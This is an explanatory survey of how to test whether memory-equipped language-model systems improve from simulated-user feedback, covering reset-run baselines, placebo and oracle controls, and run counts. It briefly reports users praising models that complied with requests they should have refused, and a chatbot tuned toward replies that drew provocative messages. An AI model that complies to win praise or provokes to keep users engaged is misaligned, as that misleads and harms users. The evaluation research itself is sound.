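# Can language-model systems learn from simulated users? How to test for improvement, and what the tests show

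## What it means for a system to learn from simulated users

A language-model system is a language model together with its instructions, its tools and any records it keeps. Companies use such systems to answer customers, write code and handle office work, and many of the systems now keep notes on past conversations to do better in later ones. Testing whether they improve is slow with human participants. Researchers have to recruit people, bring them back for many sessions and have them repeat the same request many times, because the same system can succeed on one run and fail on the next. So researchers often use a second language model as the user. They give this simulated user a role and a goal, and it makes requests, reacts to the answers and comes back as often as the experiment needs.

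A session is one conversation or task, from the user's request to its end. Most of the research concerns learning between sessions, where something from an earlier session changes what the system does in a later one.

### The learning loop

In an invented example, an online shop uses a chat assistant to handle returns. The assistant can look up orders and issue return labels, and it has the shop's written policy, which allows returns within 30 days. The warehouse staff also refuse any electrical item unless the shop has a photograph of its serial number on file, but the policy omits this rule and nobody has told the assistant about it.

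In the first session, a simulated customer asks to return a pair of headphones. The assistant checks the date and issues a return label. The simulation jumps ahead a week, and the customer comes back annoyed because the warehouse has refused the parcel. If the assistant asks why, the customer adds that the slip in the box mentions a missing photo. That complaint is the feedback, which means any signal about the quality of an answer. When the session ends, the system writes a note to its memory, a store of text outside the model. Later, a different customer wants to return an electric kettle. The system searches its notes and finds the one about the headphones, but it may or may not ask for a photo.

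*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cycle to three operations: the system retrieves from memory, acts, and updates the memory when the session ends. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, ran a full version of this cycle on 97 banking tasks with simulated customers. All three work for the company that makes the memory product they tested. Their system can search its memory during a conversation but can add to it only afterwards, so that confident mistakes made mid-conversation aren't saved. After the feedback arrives, the same model reviews the conversation and writes one rule in the form "when this happens, then do that".

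At the returns desk, the useful rule would be to get a photo of the serial number before issuing the label for any electrical item. The complaint mentioned only headphones, so the system has to infer which other items the rule should cover. A note about headphones alone would not apply to the kettle, while a note about all returns would lead the system to request needless photos from people sending back jumpers.

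### How a simulated user is made

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service systems, set a pattern that several later tests build on. A language model plays the customer, improvising the wording from a short instruction. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of the two is possible, Mei prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the only correct outcome is for the system to return the bottle and mention both 54.04 and 41.64. The system has no access to Mei's instruction, and the model playing Mei has no access to the system's database calls. When Mei has nothing more to ask, the model prints a stop signal, and a program compares the shop's database with the correct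 end state.

Writing instructions that lead to only that single outcome takes work. If an instruction leaves out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer may choose differently on each run, and the score will partly depend on that choice. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked all those with low success rates for such gaps.

The instruction can include information that exists nowhere else, as well as a role and a goal. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), the model plays an operations lead who gives a consultant a package of company records, and is told that a few rules "live only in your head". A fixed program fills in that prompt from a list of facts, so the designers can check exactly what the operations lead knows. The returns desk also needs customers with private information, so their instructions include the warehouse rule and tell them to mention it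 only after a return has failed.

A simulated user also needs rules for reacting. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), the prompt for a dissatisfied customer sets a communication style and an expectation, asks for a private assessment before each message, limits messages to 50 words and ends the conversation once the agent has adequately met the expectation. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether feedback on practice tasks helps with other tasks. Its simulated user has a persona, a level of expertise, criteria for judging answers and some fixed rules of behaviour, such as not asking the same question twice. It also gets the reference answer, which makes it an unusually well-informed critic, since few people know the right answer before they complain. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that people and simulated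 users behave differently even on τ-bench.

### Feedback in words, by button and by behaviour

Verbal feedback varies a good deal in how much information it contains. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint. A returns-desk customer, for example, might complain by rephrasing the request, saying only that the parcel came back, saying that it came back because the warehouse wants a photo, or asking for a detail the assistant left out. Only the third complaint includes the shop's rule.

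Estimates of how often people give feedback differ. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and found no explicit verdict in about 82% of them, a negative one in 17%, and praise in the remaining 1% or so. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the user messages late in long conversations. They used a small sample and counted rephrased requests as feedback, which probably explains part of the gap. Praise was rare in both studies, and it can be misleading. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tend to praise a model for going along with requests it should have refused.

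Buttons give a thinner signal. Ai and colleagues first score an answer's quality S from 1 to 10 and then draw the simulated user's click at random, with the chance of a "like" set at

P(like | S) = c · σ(1.5 (S − 7.5)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the constant c scales the curve so that the overall click rate matches figures from studies of real users. A falling curve centred on 4.5 gives the chance of a "dislike". An answer worth 10 earns a like 8.4% of the time, and an answer worth 1 earns a dislike 15% of the time. Most answers in the data score 8 or 9, so only about 0.9% of all answers earn a dislike, and a system that learned only from dislikes would need many users.

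Behaviour that users never meant as a judgement is even harder to interpret. Copying an answer suggests that it was useful, while starting over with a similar request suggests that it wasn't. But a customer who goes quiet may have received the refund or may have given up. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that steering a chatbot toward messages that drew a further reply led to more controversial messages than using any other signal the study tested, possibly because provocation keeps people typing.

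Experimenters can also give the system feedback that doesn't come from the simulated user. Tablan and colleagues had a program check the final database, then told the system either just whether it was right or wrong, or which actions it should have taken. A customer's complaint usually gives more information than the first kind of feedback and less than the second.

### What can change, and what usually stays fixed

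A system can retain experience in the text the model reads as input, in an external store that it searches, or in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) compares the trade-offs. Input text takes effect immediately, but space is limited and models use long inputs less reliably. An external store can grow, and an operator can inspect or delete single records, but stale and conflicting entries accumulate, and a useful note can rank so low in the search results that the system never finds it. Changes to the weights need no lookup afterwards, but they take a lot of computation, are hard to undo, and can damage unrelated abilities.

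Tablan and colleagues add that every weight update requires new evaluation and safety checks, and argue that many organisations lack the resources for this. Experimenters also have a reason to freeze the weights: if everything the system has learned is in a store, they can restore the original system by emptying it.

Systems also differ in what they put in the store. Ai and colleagues distinguish declarative memory from procedural memory. Declarative memory holds facts about the world or a particular user, such as "This customer bought headphones in March." Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to do a task and how earlier attempts went, such as the rule about serial numbers learned from a refused parcel.

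Some researchers deny that keeping notes is learning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) compares such stores to better-organised filing cabinets and calls for tests of methods that change the weights, where it argues knowledge resides. Most studies with frozen weights instead use a behavioural standard, which is easier to test. By this standard, the assistant has learned something if it handles the kettle case correctly because of the headphones case, wherever the lesson is kept.

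Ai and colleagues put the goal in symbols. Write θ for the weights, M for the memory and qₜ for the task at step t, so that the system's answer is f(θ, M, qₜ). Let Sₜ₋₁ be the log of all feedback on earlier answers, and let ℓ, the loss, measure how bad an answer is. In general the aim is to use Sₜ₋₁ to choose both the weights and the memory so that the loss on the next task is as small as possible. With the weights frozen, only the memory is left to choose:

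Mₜ = the M, built from Sₜ₋₁, that minimises ℓ(qₜ, f(θ, M, qₜ)).

The system has to write its notes before qₜ arrives, so it must guess what will come up. The formula also doesn't specify how qₜ relates to the earlier tasks. A stored copy of the right answer is all the system needs if qₜ exactly repeats an earlier task, but it may be useless if qₜ is new.

### Four meanings of improvement

The weakest claim is that a system corrects an answer within a session, as when the assistant asks for the photo and issues a second label after the complaint. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), including the user's comment raised the share of problems resolved in naturalistic data from 70% to 89% for the larger of two models and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. But in *Feedback Friction* (2025), models levelled off below the accuracy their feedback should have allowed,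 even though it came from a generator that had near-complete correct answers. A system can correct itself this way without retaining anything after the session, so the next headphones customer may get a label without being asked for a photo.

Giving systems a series of related tasks doesn't necessarily test whether they learn from one task to the next. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses chains of five related work assignments and compares systems that get one submission with systems that get diagnostic feedback and a second try. Feedback and a second try raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This comparison measures the combined effect of feedback and a retry, so it can't show whether experience from the first assignment helped with the third.

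Recalling an interaction is a different ability from learning from it. A system can correctly answer "headphones" when asked a week later what the customer sent back, and still mishandle the next pair a customer returns.

Tablan and colleagues set out to measure whether a system does better when the same task returns. Their system attempts each banking task four times, finishing a first attempt at every task before starting any second attempt, and it keeps its memory throughout. Improvement on repeated tasks is useful in practice, because shops do get the same request every day. But after a correction, the memory may contain the actions that solve the task, so a second attempt can succeed by looking them up.

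The most demanding claim is that the system does better on new tasks. To test it, *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) repeatedly measures accuracy on a fixed set of held-out tasks as the system's memory fills. The system never uses these tasks to update its memory. Rising accuracy on them suggests that the system has gained reusable knowledge. If accuracy rises on the practised tasks but stays flat on the held-out ones, what the system learned is not transferring to new tasks.

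New tasks must still have something in common with the old ones, or there is nothing to learn. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) asks a system 40 different questions about one database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so working out the conventions early raises its score on later questions. The designers chose odd conventions because a model that already knew them from training would look like a quick learner. Similarly, if every shop wanted photos of serial numbers, a strong model would ask for one on its first day at the returns desk. A fair test there would include both the kettle, which needs a photo, and the jumper, which doesn't.

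### Why recall tests leave the question open

The best-known recall test is LoCoMo, introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Pairs of language-model characters, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, talked to each other over as many as 35 sessions. Human annotators then edited the conversations, which average 300 turns. The test's question-answering part covers single facts, combinations of facts and the timing of events, and includes some trick questions.

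The system under test takes no part in those conversations, so it makes no decisions that could go wrong and receives no complaints. It can get a perfect score even if the feedback log S is empty, so the score cannot show whether feedback improves later work, on a repeated task or a new one. *Harness the Memory* (2026) finds the same limit in the other user-centred tests it ran, where the system reads the whole history before the first question. One of those tests includes learning from labelled examples, but the labels are correct answers, never the system's own errors.

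Recall still matters, because an assistant that loses the complaint can't act on it. But recall covers only the first steps of learning, which are keeping a record and finding it again. The system must then use the record and do better as a result. He et al. tested these later steps with tasks in which each session depends on earlier ones, such as buying a camera body and then a lens that fits. Memory systems that score near the maximum on LoCoMo did badly. No setup completed more than about 20% of tasks on average, and none completed a single group-travel plan. Some of this failure must be due to the difficulty of the tasks, since each travel plan has 30 slots to fill under interlocking constraints. The result therefore shows that LoCoMo scores are a poor guide to performance on such work, but not how much of the failure is due to memory.

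He and colleagues also class MemoryBench as a recall test, because its tasks involve no actions in an interactive environment. That seems too harsh, because MemoryBench gives systems feedback on earlier answers and then scores them on different tasks, which LoCoMo alone does not do. Only two of MemoryBench's eleven datasets, including LoCoMo, test recall of facts from long texts.

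## Which comparisons show that learning took place

As Asawa and colleagues point out, a rising score is a reliable sign of learning only when all the sessions are about equally hard. Suppose the returns-desk assistant handles 60 sessions, and its average score rises from 45 out of 100 in the first twenty to 70 in the last twenty. It may have learned the warehouse's photo rule, but the score would also have risen without any learning if most of the early customers returned kettles and most of the later ones returned jumpers, because jumpers need no photo. Simulated users can also make later sessions easier. A customer on a third visit may mention details they left out on the first, so the score could rise even if the assistant hasn't changed.

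The curve can also hide learning, because the score stays flat if the cases get harder as fast as the assistant improves. Nor does a high score show that the assistant learned. A strong model may ask sensible questions from the start and score 80 throughout without learning anything, while a weaker one works out the photo rule halfway through and finishes at 65. The experimenter needs to know how the same system would have done on the same sessions with nothing carried over from earlier ones.

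### Gain over the same system with its memory wiped

The basic comparison therefore runs the system twice. In the memory run, the assistant keeps its notes from one session to the next. In the reset run, the experimenter wipes the notes before every session and leaves everything else alone. Asawa and colleagues define the gain at session t as the difference between the two scores:

gₜ = rₜ(memory) − rₜ(reset)

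Anything that makes session t easy or hard for this system affects both runs, so it cancels out in the difference between their scores. If the returns-desk assistant averages 62 in the memory run and 54 in the reset run, its mean gain is 8 points. This supports the claim that keeping notes helped on these sessions, but it doesn't show what in the notes helped. If each version ran only once, the gain could also be due to chance.

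Eight points are also harder to find for a system that starts at 90 than for one that starts at 54. Normalized gain allows for this by dividing the mean gain by the room left above the reset run:

normalized gain = (mean memory score − mean reset score) / (maximum score − mean reset score)

For the assistant, keeping notes closed 8 / (100 − 54), or about 17%, of the gap between the reset run's score and a perfect score. This percentage can be used to compare tests with different scales and starting points, but it isn't further evidence that learning took place.

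The measure comes from education research. The physicist Richard Hake used it in a 1998 survey of about 6,000 students to compare mechanics courses whose students started with different amounts of knowledge. Hake's baseline was a test taken before the course. Asawa and colleagues use the reset run as the baseline instead, so both scores come from the same sessions.

Normalized gain can mislead near the top of the scale, where a rise from 96 to 98 counts as 50%. It can also be large when nothing was learned. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a memory method for web agents, reports results for an agent with no memory. On average across four websites, this agent solved 64.3% of tasks per attempt and 73.6% at least once in eight attempts. Calculating normalized gain from these two scores for each website gives an average of 28.8%, although the agent carried nothing from one attempt to the next.

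*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* builds its testing framework on the same subtraction and lists what must match between the two runs: the model, the task, the amount of text the system may read and look up, and the computation it may use. It also warns that a memory run often carries over more than notes. At the returns desk, the shop's database might still hold last week's labels, and the assistant could score better by reading them. Wiping the memory would not remove those labels, so the experimenter also has to restore the database before each session in both runs.

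An external store also allows partial resets. The experimenter can stop the system from writing notes, stop it from reading them, or empty the store to find out which step the gain depends on.

In another trial in the same paper, the result depended on when the system was tested. The trial ran Mem0, a widely used memory system, on 50 fixed questions from one of MemoryBench's datasets, and repeated the questions as Mem0 took in more practice conversations. The gain was 7.1 points after 64 conversations, −10.4 after 128 and −13.9 after 256. An experimenter who stopped at 64 would have reported that the system learns. Mem0 also kept writing notes while it answered the test questions, which produced small differences from the reset run even before any practice. Freezing the memory during the test avoids this.

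### Rival explanations for a gain

A positive gain shows that the memory run did better than the reset run, but learning may not be the cause. Memory runs usually also give the model more to read, and sometimes more facts, attempts or computation. Each control condition below except the last gives the comparison system one of these advantages without the lessons from experience. The last control provides the lesson directly.

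| Control condition | What the returns-desk assistant gets | What the control tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every past transcript, pasted into its input | Whether more text is enough, with no special memory design |
| Fixed store | Manuals and product pages, loaded in advance and never updated | Whether more facts are enough |
| Equal computation or repeated attempts | As many tries as the memory run had, but no notes | Whether more tries are enough |
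| Unrelated or shuffled memory | Notes from another job, or its own notes with the lessons mixed up | Whether any extra text is enough |
| Feedback withheld | The same sessions, but customers never complain | Whether practice alone is enough |
| Oracle | The photo rule, written into its instructions | How high the score could go |

A system may improve only because it has more text to read or more facts to draw on. If a memory system beats the full-history baseline when both may read the same amount of text, then selecting or organising the past must have helped. If it only ties, the system may still have learned from experience, but its memory design gave it no advantage over reading the full history. Several of the memory systems that Asawa and colleagues tested did worse than this baseline. Comparison with a fixed store tests whether adding to the store during the run helps at all. If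 a shop assistant improves just as much with a good product manual, it didn't need to learn from its customers to make that improvement.

Comparing a system with plain retrieval, which looks up the most similar past records, also shows how much of a gain comes from the system's new method. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running score for each stored record, based on how well attempts that used it turned out, and favors high-scoring records. On held-out tasks from four test sets, the average success rate was 70.9% without memory, 76.5% with plain retrieval and 79.4% with MemRL, so plain retrieval alone produced about two thirds of the improvement.

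Repeated attempts can raise a system's score even without memory. MemRL also worked through a set of practice tasks ten times and solved 79.8% of them at least once, averaged over five test sets. Without memory, a single attempt solved 63.1%, and ten attempts solved 74.3% at least once. The extra attempts therefore account for about 11 of the nearly 17 points between MemRL and a single attempt. Three of the five memory systems in the comparison, including Mem0, scored below 74.3%. A version that could learn only from its own earlier attempts at the same task reached 76.1%. That leaves 3.7 points for lessons carried from one task to another, which is what most people would mean by learning from experience.

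Extra tries sometimes explain very little of the improvement. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) gave three models a second attempt at long tasks they had failed. A second attempt without memory raised overall success by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points, and one with helpful memory raised it by 19.7 to 31.2 points. The effect of extra tries alone depends on the tasks and the model, so an experimenter can't use the figure from another study.

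**Any extra text.** The length and tone of a prompt affect a language model's output, so even useless notes can change its score. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) tested a language model driving a simulated car through a motorway merge. Without memory, the car avoided a collision in 51% of 100 test drives. Two memory systems, each using lessons from the same eight practice drives, raised this to 67% and 66%. When Jia and Li replaced the lessons with irrelevant text as long as the longer memory prompt, the car avoided a collision in 80% of drives.

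The irrelevant text made the model brake earlier, and the score rewarded braking. A script that always slowed down, with no language model, reached 98%. On a stricter measure that also required a reasonable speed, the model's score with the irrelevant text dropped to 29%, compared with 40% with no memory and 67% with the better of the two memory systems. The control therefore shows that the collision score was a poor measure of learning, but it doesn't prove that the memories were empty. The remaining advantage was also fragile. When Jia and Li drew nine other sets of practice drives, neither memory system beat the no-memory baseline on collisions with any of them.

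*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests whether experience from earlier coding jobs helps with 111 new ones in the same software projects. Five models given a relevant lesson solved between 0 and 4.5 percentage points more of the jobs than they did without memory. Three of the models were also given an irrelevant passage of everyday sentences, which lowered their scores by 0.7 to 3.4 points, so extra text can't explain the improvement. But the improvement could be due to chance, because every model's 95% interval includes zero. The irrelevant passage also noticeably reduced the number of steps for two of the three models, in one case by more than the relevant lesson did, so working faster doesn't by itself show that a model has learned.

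An average over models can hide reactions of this kind. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which studies how stored notes about a user affect the news outlets that AI systems cite, used a note about houseplants as its placebo. The note had no detectable average effect across six models, but one model cited right-leaning outlets 20 points more often when given the note. With so many comparisons, that could be due to chance, but it is still a reason to run the placebo on every model that gets the real memory.

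The experimenter can also subtract the placebo scores directly. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MC-EvoBench*, use an adjusted contrast:

adjusted contrast = M_R − ½(M_U + M_S)

M_R, M_U and M_S are the scores after related, unrelated and shuffled experience. Suppose the returns-desk assistant scores 62 with its own notes, 58 with notes of equal length from a hotel-booking desk, and 57 with its own notes after someone swaps the lessons between products, so that the photo rule appears under jumpers. The average of the last two scores is 57.5, so the adjusted contrast is 62 − 57.5 = 4.5.

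Of the 8-point gain, 3.5 points also appear when the notes hold no usable lesson, perhaps because having any notes prompts the assistant to check orders more carefully. Only the other 4.5 points, which depend on the notes being relevant, support the claim that the assistant learned something about returns. To show that it learned the photo rule in particular, the experimenter would still have to check how it now handles kettles and jumpers.

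**Practice without feedback.** A system can improve just by doing the job. The returns-desk assistant might learn how the order database is laid out even if no customer ever complains, which would be learning from experience but not from feedback. To separate the two, the experimenter runs the same sessions with customers who give no feedback, or whose complaints carry no information, and lets the assistant write notes as usual.

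A test of whether feedback helps can easily leave some of the feedback in place. *Local-First RSI* (2026) tests a loop in which a model proposes changes to a system and a program keeps only the changes that pass a check. From a baseline of 0.65, the system reached an average of 1.59 when the model saw details of past failures, 1.69 when it saw only a summary of past attempts and 1.73 when it saw both. Each version ran three times, and rescoring alone could shift a result by 0.3 to 0.4, so the differences between the versions are too small to be meaningful. In all three versions, the program still decided which changes to keep. The experiment therefore found no measurable benefit from adding detailed evidence of failure to the program's verdicts, but it can't show how the loop would perform with no feedback.

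The quality of the feedback matters as well as its presence. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system that turned plain-language questions into database queries and graded its own past answers for its memory. The system got 52.4% right without memory, 54.0% with its own generous grades, and 56.9% after a correction for the inflated grades. Both memory versions practised on the same questions, so the 2.9-point difference between them came from better feedback.

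The ceiling is the score of an oracle, a version of the system that knows the hidden rule from the start. Suppose an assistant with the photo rule in its instructions scores 80. The last 20 points depend on things the assistant could not have learned from complaints about photos. The room for learning is the 26 points between 54 and 80, and a gain of 8 covers 31% of it. If the oracle scored only 55, knowing the rule would add one point, too little for the test to detect even perfect learning.

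In a second driving test, Jia and Li used a script as the oracle. The car ahead sometimes tapped its brakes twice before stopping hard, and to succeed, a driver had to avoid the crash and still make good progress. The script, which knew what kind of car it was following, passed every time, so the task was possible. Every version with a language model failed all 20 of the dangerous drives. One of those versions had both brake taps in its input, so missing information could not have been the only problem.

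*VibeMemBench* approximates an oracle by keeping only coding tasks for which a lesson from the project's history had already helped another model. Four memory systems had to find useful lessons in that same history. In eleven of twelve pairings of memory system and model, the score was lower than without memory. Since every history contained a useful lesson, the problem was in finding or presenting it.

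### Practised tasks and held-out tasks

Each of these comparisons can use practised tasks, where the system may only be looking up a stored answer, or new ones. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates three levels of difficulty: repeating an old case or a near copy of it, solving a new case of the same kind, and applying shared structure to a different job. For the assistant, the three levels might be the same headphones, an electric kettle, and a repairs desk whose workshop also needs a photo of the serial number. Under this framework, experimenters should keep duplicates and answers out of the practice set and state exactly what the practice and test tasks have in common.

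Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, tested the same system on both practised and held-out tasks. They used AppWorld, in which an agent carries out written instructions in simulated apps, such as those for shopping, email and payments. A language model read the logs of past runs, split them into steps such as logging in or fetching data, and wrote short tips. One tip was to fetch the app's own password again if a login fails. Before each new task, the system picked five tips and added them to the agent's instructions.

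The tips came from two sets of tasks that AppWorld calls "train" and "dev". Fang and colleagues then tested the agent on both sets again and on a held-out set. AppWorld scores single tasks and whole scenarios. A scenario counts only if the agent completes every variant of a task, usually three. The last column of the table shows the normalized gain calculated from the published scores.

| Measure | Task set | Without tips | With tips | Gain | Normalized gain |
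|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | Held-out | 69.6% | 73.2% | 3.6 | 12% |
| Single tasks | Train | 86.7% | 91.1% | 4.4 | 33% |
| Single tasks | Dev | 77.2% | 89.5% | 12.3 | 54% |
| Whole scenarios | Held-out | 50.0% | 64.3% | 14.3 | 29% |
| Whole scenarios | Train | 73.3% | 83.3% | 10.0 | 37% |
| Whole scenarios | Dev | 47.4% | 73.7% | 26.3 | 50% |

On single tasks, the gains were larger on the two sets that the tips came from. Testing only the dev set would have shown a gain more than three times as large as the one on held-out tasks. On whole scenarios, the held-out gain is again the smallest when measured as a share of the scenarios the agent failed without tips. In percentage points, it is larger than the gain on the train set (14.3 against 10), but the agent already completed 73% of the train scenarios without tips, so it had less room to improve there.

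The held-out gains are still evidence that some of the tips transfer, but the only comparison is with an agent that gets no tips. It would have been easy to add a comparison with an agent given five irrelevant tips of the same length. Fang and colleagues also tried five ways of writing and choosing tips on the held-out tasks. Their single-task scores ranged from 66.7% to 73.8%, and the lowest was below that of the agent without tips. When experimenters choose a method after seeing such a spread, its score is likely to be slightly too high.

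Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between practised and held-out tasks, though its size depended on the kind of task. On coding problems, MemRL gained 11.0 points on practised tasks and 2.3 on held-out ones. On simulated household chores, it gained 17.2 points on practised tasks and 14.3 on held-out ones. Household chores share routines, such as searching a room for an object, that are still useful when the object changes. The gap for a returns desk would probably fall between these two, depending on how many of its rules cover more than one product.

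### A full audit in Minecraft

MC-EvoBench combines several of these controls in one experiment. It uses the video game Minecraft and has no simulated user, so its results are not direct evidence about learning from customers, but an experimenter could apply the same design to conversations. The agent uses a language model to plan and a second model to play the game. After each stage of a task, the agent saves a short written record of its plan and what happened, and the planner can later retrieve up to four of these records.

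Each test has a practice phase and a target phase. In the simplest one, the agent practises collecting birch logs and making planks, then does the same with acacia. The other two go from a wooden axe to a wooden shovel, and from a stone pickaxe to a stone shovel. Between the phases, Song and colleagues reset the game world and empty the agent's inventory, so that a leftover tool can't be mistaken for a learned skill. Only the saved records carry over, and the agent can't add to them during the target phase.

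The agent attempts every target under four conditions:

- with no prior experience;
- after related practice, such as the birch task before the acacia one;
- after the same number of game steps spent on unrelated tasks;
- after the related tasks in reverse order, which the benchmark calls "shuffled".

Song and colleagues repeated all of this with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. They used the same five seeds in every condition to make the conditions comparable. In total, there were 60 target runs in a single game world. The scores below are the average share of stages the agent completed.

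| Target | No prior | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled | Adjusted contrast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acacia planks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.72 to 0.82 |
| Wooden shovel | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Stone shovel | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

On this measure, the agent never did better with related practice than with no experience, and it did worse on both shovel tasks. The adjusted contrast is zero for the shovels and 0.05 for the planks, but the planks figure would be −0.19 without one of the five seeds. Two further measures, which give credit for partial progress and for items obtained, give similar results. Across all three measures, the largest contrast is 0.06 and all nine intervals include zero.

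The apparent harm is just as uncertain. The published scores for each seed give a 95% interval of about −0.40 to 0.16 for the change in score on the wooden shovel, and −0.23 to 0.03 on the stone one. Five seeds are too few to show whether the saved records hurt the agent or made no difference.

The adjusted contrast is also hard to interpret here because the benchmark shuffles tasks by reversing their order, which leaves the related subject matter in place. If an agent could learn equally well in either order, M_S would equal M_R, and subtracting half of M_S would hide half of what the agent had learned. But an agent can't make a shovel before it has any wood, and every practice run in reverse order ended when time ran out. Agents that used the records of these failed runs still scored slightly higher on all three targets than agents that used records of related practice in the normal order.

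Those related records were not much better to learn from. Agents in the related condition completed only 8% to 15% of their practice stages, so they had few successes to store. On the stone shovel, which takes eight stages, an agent with no experience completed little more than one, and most runs never reached the point where knowing how to make a pickaxe would have helped. The audit gives good grounds for rejecting a claim that this agent improved with experience, but a more capable agent with some successes to remember might still show a gain under the same controls.

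## How much scores vary by chance, and how many runs a test needs

In the Minecraft audit, five runs of every condition were not enough to show whether memory hurt the agent. Many experiments run each condition only once. Suppose the returns-desk assistant averages 62 in its memory run and 54 in its reset run, and a repeat of the whole experiment gives 57 and 58. The first experiment alone would suggest that memory raised the score by 8 points. To decide how many runs are enough, the experimenter needs to know how much scores vary when the system hasn't changed, and what causes the variation.

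### Six sources of chance

A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, by a weighted random draw, and one different word can change everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that the runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. On one task, an agent wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in another. The first run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

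Both runs used a temperature of zero, which should make the model always pick the most likely word. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still produce differences between runs. Lowering the temperature can also change what the experiment measures. One model in the study solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

The simulated user also draws its words at random. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for agents, ran its simulated user at three temperatures. The overall success rate stayed between 71.6% and 73.0%, but in one domain it rose by 15 points. Replacing the model that plays the user can change scores more. *UserProxyBench* (2026) changed only the simulated user and got average scores from 0.644 to 0.796. Using the same simulated user for both runs being compared keeps that difference out of the measured gain, but conversations with it still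 vary. In the same benchmark, agents' pass rate was 52 percentage points lower when the simulated user strayed from its goal.

Scores also vary by chance with the choice of tasks, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't reveal this variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. The second model leads by two points on every run. A different 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because the first model's count would typically change by about five.

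Task order matters when the system carries something forward. The assistant can use the lesson from a customer's complaint about the missing photo 58 times if the complaint comes in session 2 of 60, but only once if it comes in session 59. A reset run should score the same on average in either order.

Scores also depend on the grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models grade 141 answers to safety prompts. The choice of grading model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Adding questions doesn't remove a grader's general leniency, but using the same grader for the memory run and the reset run cancels it out. A grader that gives longer answers higher scores could still favour the memory run if that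 run's answers are longer.

The last source of chance variation is early lessons, which affect only systems that learn. The system can save a chance result in memory as a lesson that shapes every later session, so two runs with memory that start out identical can diverge.

### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the first of these sources on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software and automated tests check the repair. They combined three models with two sets of tools and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

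The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, which measures how far runs typically fall from their average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. One agent averaged 23.9%, with single runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. An experimenter who got the lowest run first, added a useless memory and then got the highest run would have reported a gain of five points.

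The number of runs needed depends on the standard deviation σ and the smallest true difference δ worth detecting. An average over n runs has variance σ²/n. The variances of two such averages add, so the difference between them has variance 2σ²/n. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is σ√(2/n).

To keep false alarms at 5%, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, a threshold written z_α/2. To clear that threshold in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, written z_β. Therefore

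δ ≥ (z_α/2 + z_β) · σ√(2/n), which gives n ≈ 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ²/δ².

With σ = 1.5 and δ = 2, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, so each system needs about nine runs. Detecting a difference of one point takes about 36 runs per system, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

These figures are for 500 tasks, and tests with simulated users are often much smaller. If chance affects each task separately, a 40-task version of the same test would have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(500/40), or about 5.3 points. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for that case.

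| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 | 40 tasks, σ = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 | 51 | 442 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 111 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

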